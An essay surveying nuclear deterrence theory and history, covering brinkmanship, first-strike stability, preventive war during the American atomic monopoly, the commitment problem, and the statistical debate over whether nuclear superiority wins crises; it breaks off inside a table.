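North Korea is good evidence for the claim about matching arsenals. Its population is about 7 per cent of America's and 2 per cent of China's, and Fearon argues in his chapter that before nuclear weapons such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another protected it. America's advantage in warheads has not noticeably helped it stop North Korea from building more. Waltz went further than the other two and thought that even a small, crude arsenal would deter, because no attacker could be sure of destroying every weapon. China's history partly supports him. China had a small and rather vulnerable force for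 decades and nobody attacked it, but its leaders eventually decided that the force was not enough.

The main difficulty for the theory is that the superpowers kept expanding their arsenals long after each could destroy the other, and both spent heavily on counterforce weapons. Jervis and Glaser regarded much of this as a mistake, since their theory describes what states have reason to do and governments can reason badly. Brendan Green's *The Revolution That Failed* (2020) and Keir Lieber and Daryl Press's *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020) argue instead that leaders had good grounds to doubt that their second strikes would stay secure. The disagreement is largely about how easily a state can keep its forces safe as technology improves. The arms race was mostly waste if this is easy, but some of the buildup was prudent if it takes constant effort, although prudence hardly explains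 a total of 70,300 warheads.

The premise that defenders care more is the weakest of the three. It fits a plain invasion of someone else's homeland, but in Kashmir and Taiwan both sides believe they are defending what is theirs, so the premise is little help in predicting which will give way.

### Brinkmanship and the auction of risk

If mutual deterrence makes starting a nuclear war suicidal, a threat to start one over anything less than national survival is hard to believe. Yet the United States threatened for decades to start one over West Berlin, a city deep inside East Germany that its garrison could not have held.

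Schelling's answer is "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", the title of a chapter in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960). A leader who would never deliberately choose nuclear war can still take steps that might lead to one. History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells Schelling's illustration of two quarrelling climbers, roped together at the edge of a crevasse. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but either can move to where the ground is slippery, and the other may give in before they both fall. The few thousand American soldiers in Berlin worked similarly. They could not defeat a Soviet attack, but their deaths would have made it very hard for Washington to stop fighting, and neither side could be sure where the fighting would end.

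The highest risk a state should accept depends on what it has at stake. Let V be the value of prevailing compared with backing down, L the loss from nuclear war compared with backing down, and r the chance that standing firm leads to war. If standing firm otherwise brings success, it is worthwhile when

(1 − r)V > rL, or r < V / (V + L).

If a state values a territory at 1 and would lose 99 in a war, it should accept a risk of war of up to 1 per cent. A rival that values the territory five times as highly, and would lose as much in a war, should accept nearly 5 per cent. The rival can therefore raise the risk to 2 per cent and expect the first state to yield, even if the rival has the weaker army.

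Fearon describes this as a change from wrestling matches to auctions. In a wrestling match, size, strength and skill decide the outcome. In a nuclear crisis, states bid by taking risks, or in the extreme by launching limited nuclear attacks, and a side that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid. How much each side cares about the dispute matters at least as much as the balance of conventional forces. Unlike in an ordinary auction, the winner and the loser both run whatever risk the bidding has reached.

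States in a crisis also don't know how much risk the other will accept. Robert Powell, who built mathematical models of brinkmanship in the 1980s, showed that if each side knew the other's limit, the one with the lower limit would give in at once and there would be no crisis. When neither knows, each has reason to hold on a little longer in the hope that the other will give way. The more determined state may still lose, because it may back down in the mistaken belief that its rival is even more determined.

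Powell's earlier models gave almost no role to conventional strength. In *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015), he let the challenger choose how much force to use. More force improves its chances on the battlefield but raises the risk of nuclear war. The challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the side that cares more about the dispute. A strong army is therefore still useful in a nuclear crisis, but using all of it may be too dangerous.

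### Crisis stability

Brinkmanship becomes much more dangerous if striking first brings an advantage. Schelling compared the problem to meeting an armed burglar in one's house at night. Both people might prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But each may shoot because he fears the other is about to, and each knows the other has the same fear. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether this mutual fear could lead two perfectly rational players to attack.

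A crisis is stable in this sense if neither side has reason to strike first out of fear. In 1989, Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general at RAND, and his colleague David Thaler built an index to measure the part of this stability that depends on weapons. Kent explained the method in a 2008 RAND memoir. He disliked the usual comparison of a first strike with continued peace, because in a severe crisis a leader may doubt that peace will continue. He thought the leader should instead compare the harm from striking first with the harm from being struck multiplied by the chance that the enemy will strike.

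Kent and Thaler gave each side a cost of war:

C = own damage + 0.3 × (1 − damage to the enemy),

where damage is the share of what a country values, such as its people and industry, that the war destroys. The 0.3 reflects their assumption that leaders care more about limiting their own losses than about inflicting losses on the enemy. Each side's cost of going first is then divided by its cost of going second, and the index is the product of the two ratios. It is 1 when going first brings no benefit and 0 when either side could strike first at no cost.

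The following invented cases assume two identical rivals, with the side that is struck first always losing 90 per cent of what it values.

| Damage to the side that strikes first | Cost of going first | Cost of going second | Ratio | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.88 | 0.945 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 60% | 0.63 | 1.02 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 20% | 0.23 | 1.14 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

If continued peace involves no losses, the ratio is how sure a leader must be of an enemy attack to expect fewer losses from striking first. In the top row, the leader would have to be more than 93 per cent sure. In the bottom row, 25 per cent would be enough, and the enemy's leader would know that.

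Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) applied this reasoning to the superpowers in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* and found that neither had a great incentive to strike first. They also concluded that the types of weapon and the way states base them affect stability more than the numbers do. Arms cuts could even reduce stability. A country that halves its submarine fleet without keeping a larger share of it at sea halves the part of its force that is hardest to destroy. Putting several warheads on each silo missile also increases the temptation to strike, because two attacking warheads might then destroy ten. The 2010 US Nuclear Posture Review favoured removing extra warheads from American silo missiles for this reason (Carnegie Endowment, 2013). Missile defences usually reduce first-strike stability as well, according to Kent and Thaler (1990) in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*.

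Kent concluded that putting forces on alert early in a crisis makes war less likely, because submarines at sea and dispersed launchers are harder to destroy. He was right that they are harder to destroy, but an enemy that sees submarines leaving port may think an attack is coming. The index leaves out fear, misjudgement and false information, which Kent considered real dangers that nobody could quantify. He preferred forces that are safe every day and need no special orders in a crisis.

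### The stability-instability paradox

If both sides have secure second strikes and neither would start a nuclear war, a state might feel free to fight a smaller war. Glenn Snyder described this possibility in 1965, and scholars now call it the stability-instability paradox. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager, 2024) describes the standard version, in which steps that make nuclear war less likely, such as building secure second strikes, make conventional war more likely.

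The paradox is hard to reconcile with brinkmanship, which assumes that a small war might get out of control. Nuclear weapons do little to prevent small wars if the risk of escalation is negligible. A substantial risk helps to prevent them but also means that one could become a catastrophe.

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Within a year, Pakistani soldiers had occupied mountain positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. Pakistan's government falsely claimed they were Kashmiri militants. India fought for more than two months to recover the positions, and roughly a thousand soldiers died. The Indian government ordered its air force not to cross the line. Pakistan withdrew the last of its men in July 1999 under American pressure.

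The war came soon after the tests, but it is weaker evidence for the paradox than it looks because both arsenals were then small and probably vulnerable. S. Paul Kapur's *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (2005) argues that Pakistan acted because it expected the real danger of escalation to restrain India's stronger army and bring in outside mediators. On this account nuclear instability encouraged the war, whereas the standard paradox holds that nuclear stability encourages such wars. Pakistan had also sent disguised fighters into Kashmir in 1965, long before it had the bomb, so nuclear weapons may have made less difference than the dates suggest. The outcome fits the theory of the nuclear revolution better, since Pakistan failed to change the status quo. The nuclear balance also seems to have given neither government much help. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't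 Matter* (2026), which re-examines Kargil and three earlier crises, found that leaders did not feel nuclear superiority gave them leverage.

By May 2025, India and Pakistan each had about 170 warheads or more. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India fired missiles at targets in Pakistan, including in the heartland province of Punjab, which it had not attacked since 1971. The two countries fought for four days, striking each other's air bases, before a ceasefire. India struck much deeper into Pakistan than it had during the Kargil conflict, though far fewer people died.

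Under the standard paradox, states should act more boldly as their arsenals become larger and more secure. The change in India's behaviour is consistent with this but does little to confirm it, because India had also acquired accurate long-range conventional missiles that it lacked in 1999, and its leaders were under strong public pressure to punish Pakistan. Both governments still stopped after four days, which suggests they thought nuclear war was possible.

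Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is a stronger case, although Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and the nuclear balance was between Russia and NATO. President Biden refused to send American troops, saying that a direct fight between NATO and Russia would be the third world war. Russia did not openly bomb the depots in Poland that much of Ukraine's Western equipment passed through. Mutual deterrence kept the nuclear powers from fighting each other and gave Russia more freedom to fight Ukraine.

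The United States might have stayed out of the war in Ukraine even if Russia had no nuclear weapons, since it had no treaty obligation to defend Ukraine. But it had none to defend Kuwait either, and in 1991 it led a coalition that drove out Iraq's army. Iraq had no nuclear weapons. Russia's nuclear arsenal was probably an important reason for the difference, along with its much larger conventional forces.

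Ukraine also tested how well nuclear weapons protect the state that has them. In August 2024 its army invaded Russia's Kursk region and held part of it for months, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons. Fearon's distinction between vital and marginal territory helps explain this, because the loss of about a hundred border settlements did not threaten the Russian state. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones smuggled deep into Russia to destroy nuclear-capable bombers parked in the open, where they were most vulnerable. Russia still had its submarines and land-based missiles, so the loss barely affected its ability to retaliate against NATO. It responded to the attack with conventional missiles and drones.

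## Monopoly and preventive war: the American lead after 1945

The United States was the only nuclear power from August 1945 until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Mutual nuclear deterrence was not yet possible, because no rival could answer an American atomic attack in kind. This period is the closest historical test of nuclear dominance. The United States got few of the concessions it wanted from the Soviet Union, and some well-placed people thought it was wasting the opportunity.

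### How strong the monopoly was

The size of the stockpile was a closely kept secret. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put atomic weapons under civilian control, complained in 1949 that only a few officials knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010). The Department of Energy later declassified the numbers. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher numbers, but they follow the same pattern.

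| Year | Department of Energy | Gartner |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 |

For most of its nuclear monopoly, the United States had very few bombs. By the official count, it had thirteen in 1947, with a combined yield of 0.26 megatons, less than that of one of the larger warheads on American submarines today. Early that year none was fully assembled, and a large team needed about two days to assemble one. Only about thirty bombers could carry the bombs, and they needed overseas bases to reach most Soviet targets. The 1947 war plan nevertheless called for destroying 24 Soviet cities, according to *How the West Almost Turned the Cold War Hot*.

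The force was much larger by 1949, but it was still not enough to win a war quickly. The historian David Holloway describes a May 1949 study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, which concluded that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The study projected about 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but predicted that the bombing would not stop the Soviet army from advancing rapidly into western Europe.

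The United States had a nuclear monopoly but not military dominance. It could do terrible damage, but it could not disarm the Soviet Union or protect its own allies. The Soviet Union could retaliate against Western Europe, so each side deterred the other even before the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons.

Some of this weakness was a choice. The United States cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to 1.5 million in two years, and it could have built bombs and bombers faster. A government determined to dominate might have come much closer to doing so than Truman's did.

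### The case for using the lead

The military historian Gian Gentile writes that the idea of preventive war became widespread after 1945, although American leaders were often cryptic about it because striking first offended a strong national ideal. The argument for acting before the monopoly ended had five premises:

1. The Soviet Union will soon build a bomb unless someone stops it.
2. Once both countries have bombs, they will probably fight sooner or later.
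3. That war would be far more destructive than one fought now.
4. The United States could win a war now at a bearable cost.
5. Nothing short of war, or a believable threat of it, will stop the Soviet programme.

The Soviet test confirmed premise 1, and premise 3 was plainly true. The Joint Chiefs' study cast serious doubt on premise 4. Premise 2 matters because an early war is certain to cause losses, while a later one might never happen. If the later war would be k times as bad, fighting now reduces expected losses only if the chance of the later war is above 1/k, or 10 per cent for a war ten times as bad. The threshold is higher if the loser of the early war could rebuild and fight again.

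No such war has happened in 77 years, which counts against the view that one was nearly certain. It is much weaker evidence against an estimate of 15 per cent, because even at that risk, war would probably not have happened.

John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and an adviser on nuclear weapons, was among the most impatient advocates of preventive war. *Life* magazine reported after his death that he had asked why the United States should bomb the Soviet Union tomorrow rather than today. In 1950 Major General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to, and the Air Force suspended him.

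### What Bertrand Russell proposed

The philosopher Bertrand Russell went to prison for opposing the First World War and later campaigned against nuclear weapons, so his statements from these years have been especially controversial. In October 1945 he proposed an American-led confederation that would keep the peace by force and that the Soviet Union would be welcome to join. If it refused after time to reflect, he wrote, "a casus belli" (a pretext for war) "would not be difficult to find". He later wanted the West to threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control of atomic energy.

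In *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, Blitz argues that Russell's threat was conditional and meant to prevent war. The Soviet Union could have avoided attack by complying, whereas von Neumann's remark offered it no such option. Russell's policy was compellence rather than a call for immediate war.

But Russell often expected the threat to fail, so recommending it came close to recommending war. In a 1948 article he ranked the outcomes he thought possible, from best to worst, as an agreed division of the world, an early war that America won, a Russian victory, and a draw that would lead to yet another war. He thought agreement unlikely and wrote that he expected war. In a letter that May to Walter Marseille, an American psychiatrist, he said war would be worthwhile even if western Europe were lost to civilization for centuries.

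In November 1948 Russell told an audience at Westminster School in London that continued Soviet aggression would leave three choices: war before the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, war afterwards, or submission. He ruled out submission and clearly preferred the earlier war. After hostile press reports, he denied having urged an immediate attack.

Bertrand Russell later gave conflicting accounts of whether he had advocated preventive atomic war. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported it a Communist invention. When the BBC interviewer John Freeman asked him in 1959 whether he had advocated such a war, he replied that it was entirely true and that he did not repent. He then described a threat, adding that nobody can threaten without being prepared to have the bluff called. In his autobiography he claimed he had given the advice casually, in a private letter and one speech, and had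 soon forgotten it. Blitz shows that Russell had given it publicly many times, and attributes the contradictions to exasperation with his critics. Russell's biographer Ronald Clark thought he was trying to hide an embarrassing period.

### The commitment problem

A declining state can be tempted to go to war even if its rival has no wish for conquest. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) argues that because war is costly, there is always some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. But a rising state may be unable to make that settlement last, because nobody can enforce its promise not to demand more once it is stronger. Fearon calls this a commitment problem.

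Suppose two states dispute a territory that yields 10 units of income a year. Each values next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's, so holding the territory for ever is worth 100. The winner of a war would take the whole territory, and the war would cost each side 15. One state is declining, and its chance of winning is 80 per cent this year but only 40 per cent from next year onwards.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect

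0.8 × 100 − 15 = 65.

If it waits, the rising state will leave it only what it could expect from fighting next year, which is 0.4 × 100 − 15 = 25. That is worth 22.5 today. Even if the rising state hands over all of this year's income to keep the peace, waiting is worth

10 + 0.9 × 25 = 32.5.

The declining state therefore attacks, even though both states would do better under a permanent split of 80 for the declining state and 20 for the rising one. The rising state could expect only 0.2 × 100 − 15 = 5 from war. But the split would not last, because next year the rising state could demand 75, and the declining state would do no better by fighting than by accepting.

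Fearon's general condition for war is

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, δ is the weight each side gives to next year, and c is the declining state's cost of war, measured in years of income. In the example the left side is 0.34 and the right side is 0.015. The formula assumes that the declining state could still gain something by fighting next year. If war would cost it more than 70, it does better to keep the peace now and accept a bad settlement later. Even a small nuclear force can raise the cost that far.

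The declining state in this model fears the peace terms it will have to accept once it is weaker, not a later attack. German leaders in 1914 worried about Russia's growing army partly because a stronger Russia could press its claims in the Balkans. Fearon does not think this worry alone caused the war, but it made Germany more willing to risk one. Powell (2006) found the same basic mechanism in attacks by states that want the advantage of striking first, and in disputes over territory that would strengthen whoever got it. A state about to lose a temporary lead in AI could face the same problem.

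### Why Truman and Eisenhower refused

In a September 1950 broadcast, Truman called preventive war a weapon of dictators. NSC-68, a policy paper his advisers had completed that April, gave fuller reasons for rejecting it. NSC-68 said that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" for Americans, and that many people, especially in western Europe, would doubt that the war was just, which would make it hard to build a stable order afterwards. It also said that atomic attacks alone would not make the Soviet government surrender, and that the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. The moral and military objections supported the same decision, so it is hard to tell which mattered more.

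In mid-1949 American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in 1953, so leaders who believed they had four more years also had less reason to start a preventive war. The loudest public calls for one came in 1950, after the monopoly had ended and the Korean War had begun.

George Quester's *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000) treats American restraint as a puzzle. Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) showed that worry about losing the lead went well beyond a few generals and affected American policy until about 1954. Eisenhower shared the worry, and in September 1953 he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that if the burden of an endless arms race became intolerable, the country might have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best moment.

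Eisenhower rejected preventive war. In June 1954 he asked senior officers what they would do with a victory that left starvation and ruin from the Elbe to Vladivostok. By the end of that year, his administration had formally ruled out preventive war in its policy papers. The Soviet Union had by then tested a thermonuclear device and had bombers that could reach the United States on one-way missions, so war threatened the United States with much more damage than it had under Truman in 1948. Eisenhower's restraint is therefore weaker evidence than Truman's that a state with a true monopoly would hold back.

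### What the monopoly bought

The monopoly did not free eastern Europe. According to the International Churchill Society (2024), Winston Churchill wanted to use the bomb to force the Red Army to withdraw, but he lost office in July 1945. Soviet foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov made no important concessions at a meeting of foreign ministers in London that September, and he joked about whether his American counterpart had an atomic bomb in his pocket. Communists took full control of Czechoslovakia in February 1948.

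With the Baruch Plan, the United States tried to turn its temporary lead into lasting safety. Bernard Baruch, a financier and Truman's chosen delegate, presented it to the United Nations in June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would control uranium and all dangerous atomic work, send inspectors, and impose penalties that no great power could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and give up its stock once the controls were working.

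In theory, this could have solved the commitment problem, because an outside body would hold the source of future strength. But during the transition, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and stop its own programme while the United States still had bombs, trusting that the Americans would later give them up. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons before setting up any system of control. That would have required the Americans to disarm while trusting a closed society not to build bombs in secret. Soviet opposition blocked the plan, and the negotiations failed.

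It might have failed even with a fairer timetable. Joseph Stalin used disarmament mainly as propaganda, according to the encyclopedia article *Arms Control*. Two weeks after Hiroshima, he had ordered an all-out effort to build a Soviet bomb, and the American lead had given him a strong reason to hurry.

In June 1948, despite the American atomic monopoly, the Soviet Union cut the land routes to the western sectors of Berlin. Truman sent B-29s, the type of bomber used at Hiroshima, to Britain, but these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. American and British planes supplied the city for nearly a year, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949 without winning his main demands. Fear of atomic war may have been one reason Soviet forces did not shoot down the transport planes, but the airlift itself had removed much of the pressure on the city.

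Defenders of the monopoly can reply that its greatest success was deterring a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Churchill claimed in 1949 that only the American bomb had saved Europe from communism and London from bombardment. Western Europe was weak, and the Soviet army was much larger than the forces facing it.

But the visible result would be the same whether the bomb deterred an invasion or Stalin never planned one. The Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people in the war and had much to rebuild. Attacking western Europe would also have meant fighting the United States, which had the world's largest economy, with or without atomic bombs. Historians have found little evidence in the Soviet archives that Stalin intended to invade. This weakens Churchill's claim but does not refute it, because Stalin might have formed such plans if the United States had been less dangerous. *Stalin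 and the Bomb* (1994), a history of the Soviet programme, suggests that the monopoly probably made Stalin more careful about using force but also less willing to compromise, for fear of seeming weak.

### The plan to stop the Chinese bomb

In the early 1960s American officials again considered preventive action, this time against China, which could not hit the United States. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, traced the discussions through declassified documents. President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test was likely to be the worst event of the decade. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed measures from sabotage and blockade to the use of a tactical nuclear weapon, but warned that using force openly was unrealistic unless the Soviet Union joined in or at least approved.

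The Soviet Union would not help. Nikita Khrushchev told the American envoy Averell Harriman in July that China would become more restrained once it had the bomb, since countries without one shouted loudest. In September Kennedy discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, but doubted that planes carrying 300 to 500 men could safely reach a site as distant as Baotou. By December the Joint Chiefs had drawn up a plan for conventional bombing. The plan required many sorties, and the Chiefs suggested studying a nuclear attack as well.

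Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, did the most to weaken the case for attacking China's nuclear sites. In an October 1963 study he concluded that China wanted the bomb mainly to deter attacks on its territory and that a small arsenal would not change the balance of power in Asia. In April 1964 he examined the possible forms of attack and found that destroying the known sites might delay China by four or five years, but that there might be others the United States didn't know about. China could also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases and then rebuild underground. He thought the main benefit of an attack would be to remove India's immediate reason for building a bomb, and perhaps Japan's.

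On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided that letting China test a nuclear weapon was better than an unprovoked American attack, and he agreed. He was seven weeks from an election in which he was running as the candidate of peace. The advisers kept open the option of striking China's nuclear facilities if war began for another reason. They also approached the Soviet Union again about joint action, without success.

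China exploded its first bomb on 16 October. The bomb used uranium enriched at Lanzhou, in a plant that Robert Johnson had thought might never be finished. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb and had misidentified a fuel plant at Baotou as the reactor that would produce the plutonium. A successful raid on Baotou alone would have left the Lanzhou plant standing.

China promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and the wave of aggression Kennedy feared from a nuclear China did not come. China did fight Soviet border troops in 1969 and invade Vietnam in 1979, but it had also fought in Korea and against India before it had the bomb. The Soviet Union threatened China's nuclear sites during the 1969 fighting but did not attack them. Burr and Richelson suggest that China's bomb may have hastened President Nixon's opening to the country, because he thought a nuclear China required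 a new approach.

The worry about India was better founded. After China's first nuclear test, George Rathjens of the American arms control agency argued that Robert Johnson had given too little weight to how a strike on China would affect other countries' nuclear plans. India tested a nuclear device in 1974, partly because of China, and Pakistan then built a bomb because of India. Burr and Richelson have no doubt that attacking China would have done far more harm than good. They are probably right, given how little American officials knew about the targets, but the comparison has to include the Indian and Pakistani arsenals.

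Governments have been more willing to attack when the target was a single known reactor. Israel bombed one in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Syria never rebuilt its reactor, but Iraq responded by expanding its nuclear effort in secret and was still working on a bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991.

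## Whether the larger arsenal prevails in a crisis

The American nuclear monopoly ended in 1949, but in 1962 the United States still had about eight times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union. This was nuclear superiority, which means having a larger or more capable arsenal than a rival that can still retaliate. Unlike a state that has a monopoly or could disarm its rival, a state with only superiority would be hit in return. At best it would come out of a nuclear war less damaged than its enemy.

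If each side can wreck the other's cities, the theory of the nuclear revolution implies that further warheads give neither side an advantage in a dispute. Many American officials disagree. According to the Stimson Center, a bipartisan congressional commission concluded in 2023 that the United States needed a nuclear force that was larger, different in composition, or both, to face Russia and China together. One of the commission's twelve members was Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University and the leading academic defender of nuclear superiority.

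### How a lead could matter

Kroenig set out his theory in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013) and expanded it in a 2018 book, *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy*. He starts from brinkmanship, and his argument has four steps:

1. In a serious crisis between nuclear powers, the side that will accept the greater risk of war wins, unless the crisis ends in disaster.
2. The risk a state will accept depends partly on how much it would lose in a war.
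3. A state with a larger arsenal can destroy more of its enemy's weapons and more of its enemy's country, so it expects to lose less than the enemy does.
4. The superior state will therefore accept more risk and win more often.

The earlier formula for the highest risk a state should accept, V / (V + L), shows how this works. Suppose both states value a territory at 1, but the inferior state would lose 99 in a war and the superior state only 49. The inferior state should accept a risk of at most 1 per cent and the superior state 2 per cent, so the superior state can outlast it. If the inferior state values the territory twice as highly, its limit also rises to about 2 per cent and the advantage disappears. If both states value the territory at 1 but would lose 99 and 98, their limits are practically the same.

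Most of the dispute over the theory is about which of these numbers is closest to the truth. Kroenig's book quotes Harold Brown, then secretary of the Air Force, who told a Senate hearing in 1968 that even 25 per cent casualties might not deter an enemy if American casualties were disproportionately higher. Critics answer that no leader would find much comfort in losing fewer cities than the other side. The Stimson Center also says Kroenig contradicts himself by measuring the harm of war in deaths while favouring attacks on weapons rather than cities. That objection fails, because destroying a missile on the ground saves the people it would have killed. It is harder to say whether a superior state could save enough people to change its leaders' decisions.

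### Two tests with different answers

Kroenig tested the theory on twenty crises with nuclear-armed states on both sides, taken from the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) project, a standard academic list. Some crises involved more than two nuclear powers, so the twenty yielded 26 opposing pairs. He entered each pair twice, once from each side's point of view, which made 52 observations. The ICB project classes each state's result as victory, compromise, stalemate or defeat, and Kroenig counted only victory as success.

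States with the larger nuclear arsenal achieved their basic goals in 53 per cent of crises, and states with the smaller one in 15 per cent, or roughly 14 wins against 4. The link held after adjustment for conventional strength and for how states get into crises. A later chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, put the superior state's chance of success at more than ten times the inferior state's. The raw ratio is only about three and a half to one, so the larger figure must depend heavily on statistical adjustments.

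Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached a very different conclusion in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, published in the same issue of *International Organization*. They argued that a compellent threat works best when the state making it could seize what it wants, or could carry out the threat without much harm to itself. Nuclear weapons are bad at both, because they cannot occupy a province and the consequences of using them would far outweigh what the attacker could gain in most disputes.

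| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 52 observations from 20 crises, up to 2001 | More than 200 compellent threats, 1918–2001 |
| States | Nuclear-armed on both sides | With and without nuclear weapons |
| Success means | Achieving one's basic goals, including keeping things as they are | The target gives in to a demand for change |
| Main finding | States with larger arsenals win more often | Threats by nuclear states work no better than others |

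Sechser and Fuhrmann reported an even wider gap in their 2017 book. According to the Stimson Center, they found that states with a nuclear monopoly over their target succeeded in 16 per cent of their coercion attempts, compared with 33 per cent for states without nuclear weapons.

Both findings could be true, since a larger arsenal might help a state keep what it has without helping it take anything from others. But the choice of evidence also matters. In 2009, Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal used the ICB crises to study nuclear monopolists and found that they did better than other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann later found the reverse when they studied threats.

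### The authors' exchange in 2013

That March the political science blog *The Duck of Minerva* invited Kroenig, Sechser and Fuhrmann to debate. Kroenig (2013) first challenged Sechser and Fuhrmann's list of threats. In their main results, a show of force during the crisis was almost the only factor that predicted whether a threat would work. In some of the models in their online appendix, threats were more likely to succeed when made by states without nuclear weapons and by states with weaker conventional forces. Kroenig thought results this odd had to come from faulty data.

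Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III*, rightly replied that researchers should judge data by the collection method, not by whether they like the results. A reader of the blog sensibly suggested that the pattern arises because weak states start confrontations only when the odds favour them. Kroenig rejected this explanation, but it is hard to rule out with data that contain only the threats states chose to make.

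Kroenig also complained that his opponents had ignored half a century of work on how a state can make a suicidal threat believable. Sechser and Fuhrmann answered that this work showed how such threats might succeed but offered little evidence that they do.

Their own criticism of Kroenig started with the double entries, which they compared to an exit poll that lists every voter twice. Kroenig (2013), in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV*, pointed out that both sides in a crisis can achieve their goals, or neither, so a single entry would lose information. When he counted by crisis, a superior state achieved its goals in 55 per cent of the twenty and an inferior state in 20 per cent. The pattern therefore does not come from double counting, though the 52 entries are not all independent evidence because they come from only twenty crises.

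Sechser and Fuhrmann also objected to Kroenig's treatment of alliances. In the 1961 Berlin Wall crisis, the Soviet Union got its way although the United States had a much larger arsenal, which looks like evidence against superiority. But Kroenig's method paired the Soviet Union separately with Britain and France, which had smaller arsenals, so the crisis produced four observations that fitted his theory. When Sechser and Fuhrmann counted allied arsenals together, the effect of superiority disappeared. Kroenig replied that it would be absurd to count American bombs as British ones in the Suez crisis of 1956, when the United States pressed Britain and France to abandon their attack on Egypt. He had also run the test without states that had a nuclear-armed protector, and his finding held. Neither way of counting arsenals works for both crises, and each side had chosen the crisis that suited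 its own.

Finally, Sechser and Fuhrmann doubted that many of the twenty crises involved nuclear coercion. In 1964, for example, American aircraft carried Belgian paratroopers to the Congo to rescue hostages from rebels whom the Soviet Union supported. The Soviet government protested, and the data record an American victory. Kroenig answered that the line between compellence and deterrence is often blurred, and asked whether the status quo in the Cuban crisis was the situation before the missiles arrived or after. His point is fair for Cuba, but it does not make the Congo a case of nuclear coercion, because the United States neither demanded nor obtained anything from the Soviet Union.

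### Recounting the crises

Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev (2013), in *Survivability not Superiority*, reran Kroenig's analysis two months later. A faulty variable had sorted the observations into 17 groups instead of 26 pairs, which made the result look more certain than it was. In Kroenig's full model, the chance of seeing a link this strong if superiority had no effect was 0.3 per cent. Correcting the mistake raised it to 3.9 per cent, and a better adjustment for the small sample raised it to 7.2 per cent, above the customary limit of 5 per cent. The estimated effect stayed the same throughout, and the difference between 4 and 7 per cent has little practical importance.

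The coding of the crises is a bigger problem. Higgins and colleagues wanted to drop the Congo case. They also wanted to drop France in 1961, which had no usable bombs, and Israel in 1967, which they thought had none either. They disputed the outcomes of three other crises. Estimates of both the Indian and Pakistani arsenals around 2000 ran as high as 90 warheads and overlapped so much that Higgins and colleagues thought neither state should count as superior.

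They then asked how confident a reader would have to be in these changes to abandon Kroenig's finding. Giving each change only a 5 per cent chance of being right was enough to push the result past the looser 10 per cent limit for statistical significance, though at 7.2 per cent it was already close. The finding's dependence on just two outcomes is more damaging. Kroenig had departed from the ICB project's coding of the Korean War and the 1969 Sino-Soviet border crisis, and treating his version and the project's as equally likely was enough to make the finding insignificant.

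The data also don't separate the effects of nuclear and conventional strength. In all but two pairs, the state with the larger arsenal had stronger conventional forces as well. Statistical controls can't solve this problem because there are too few cases in which a state had only one of the two advantages.

Having a secure second strike did correlate with victory in nearly every version of the analysis. This fits the theory of the nuclear revolution, since a state that fears losing its weapons has more reason to back down. But the finding comes from the same small set of crises, and Higgins and colleagues advised extreme caution about it.

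Kroenig's theory also implies that a big lead helps more than a small one. The Carnegie Endowment's *When Nuclear Superiority Isn’t Superior* (2023) tested this, drawing on research by Abby Fanlo and Lauren Sukin. They counted a state as superior only if its arsenal was some multiple of its rival's, tried every possible multiple, and each time left out the more evenly matched crises.

| Minimum lead that counts as superiority | What the ICB crises up to 2010 show |
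|---|---|
| One more weapon than the rival | Superior states win more often |
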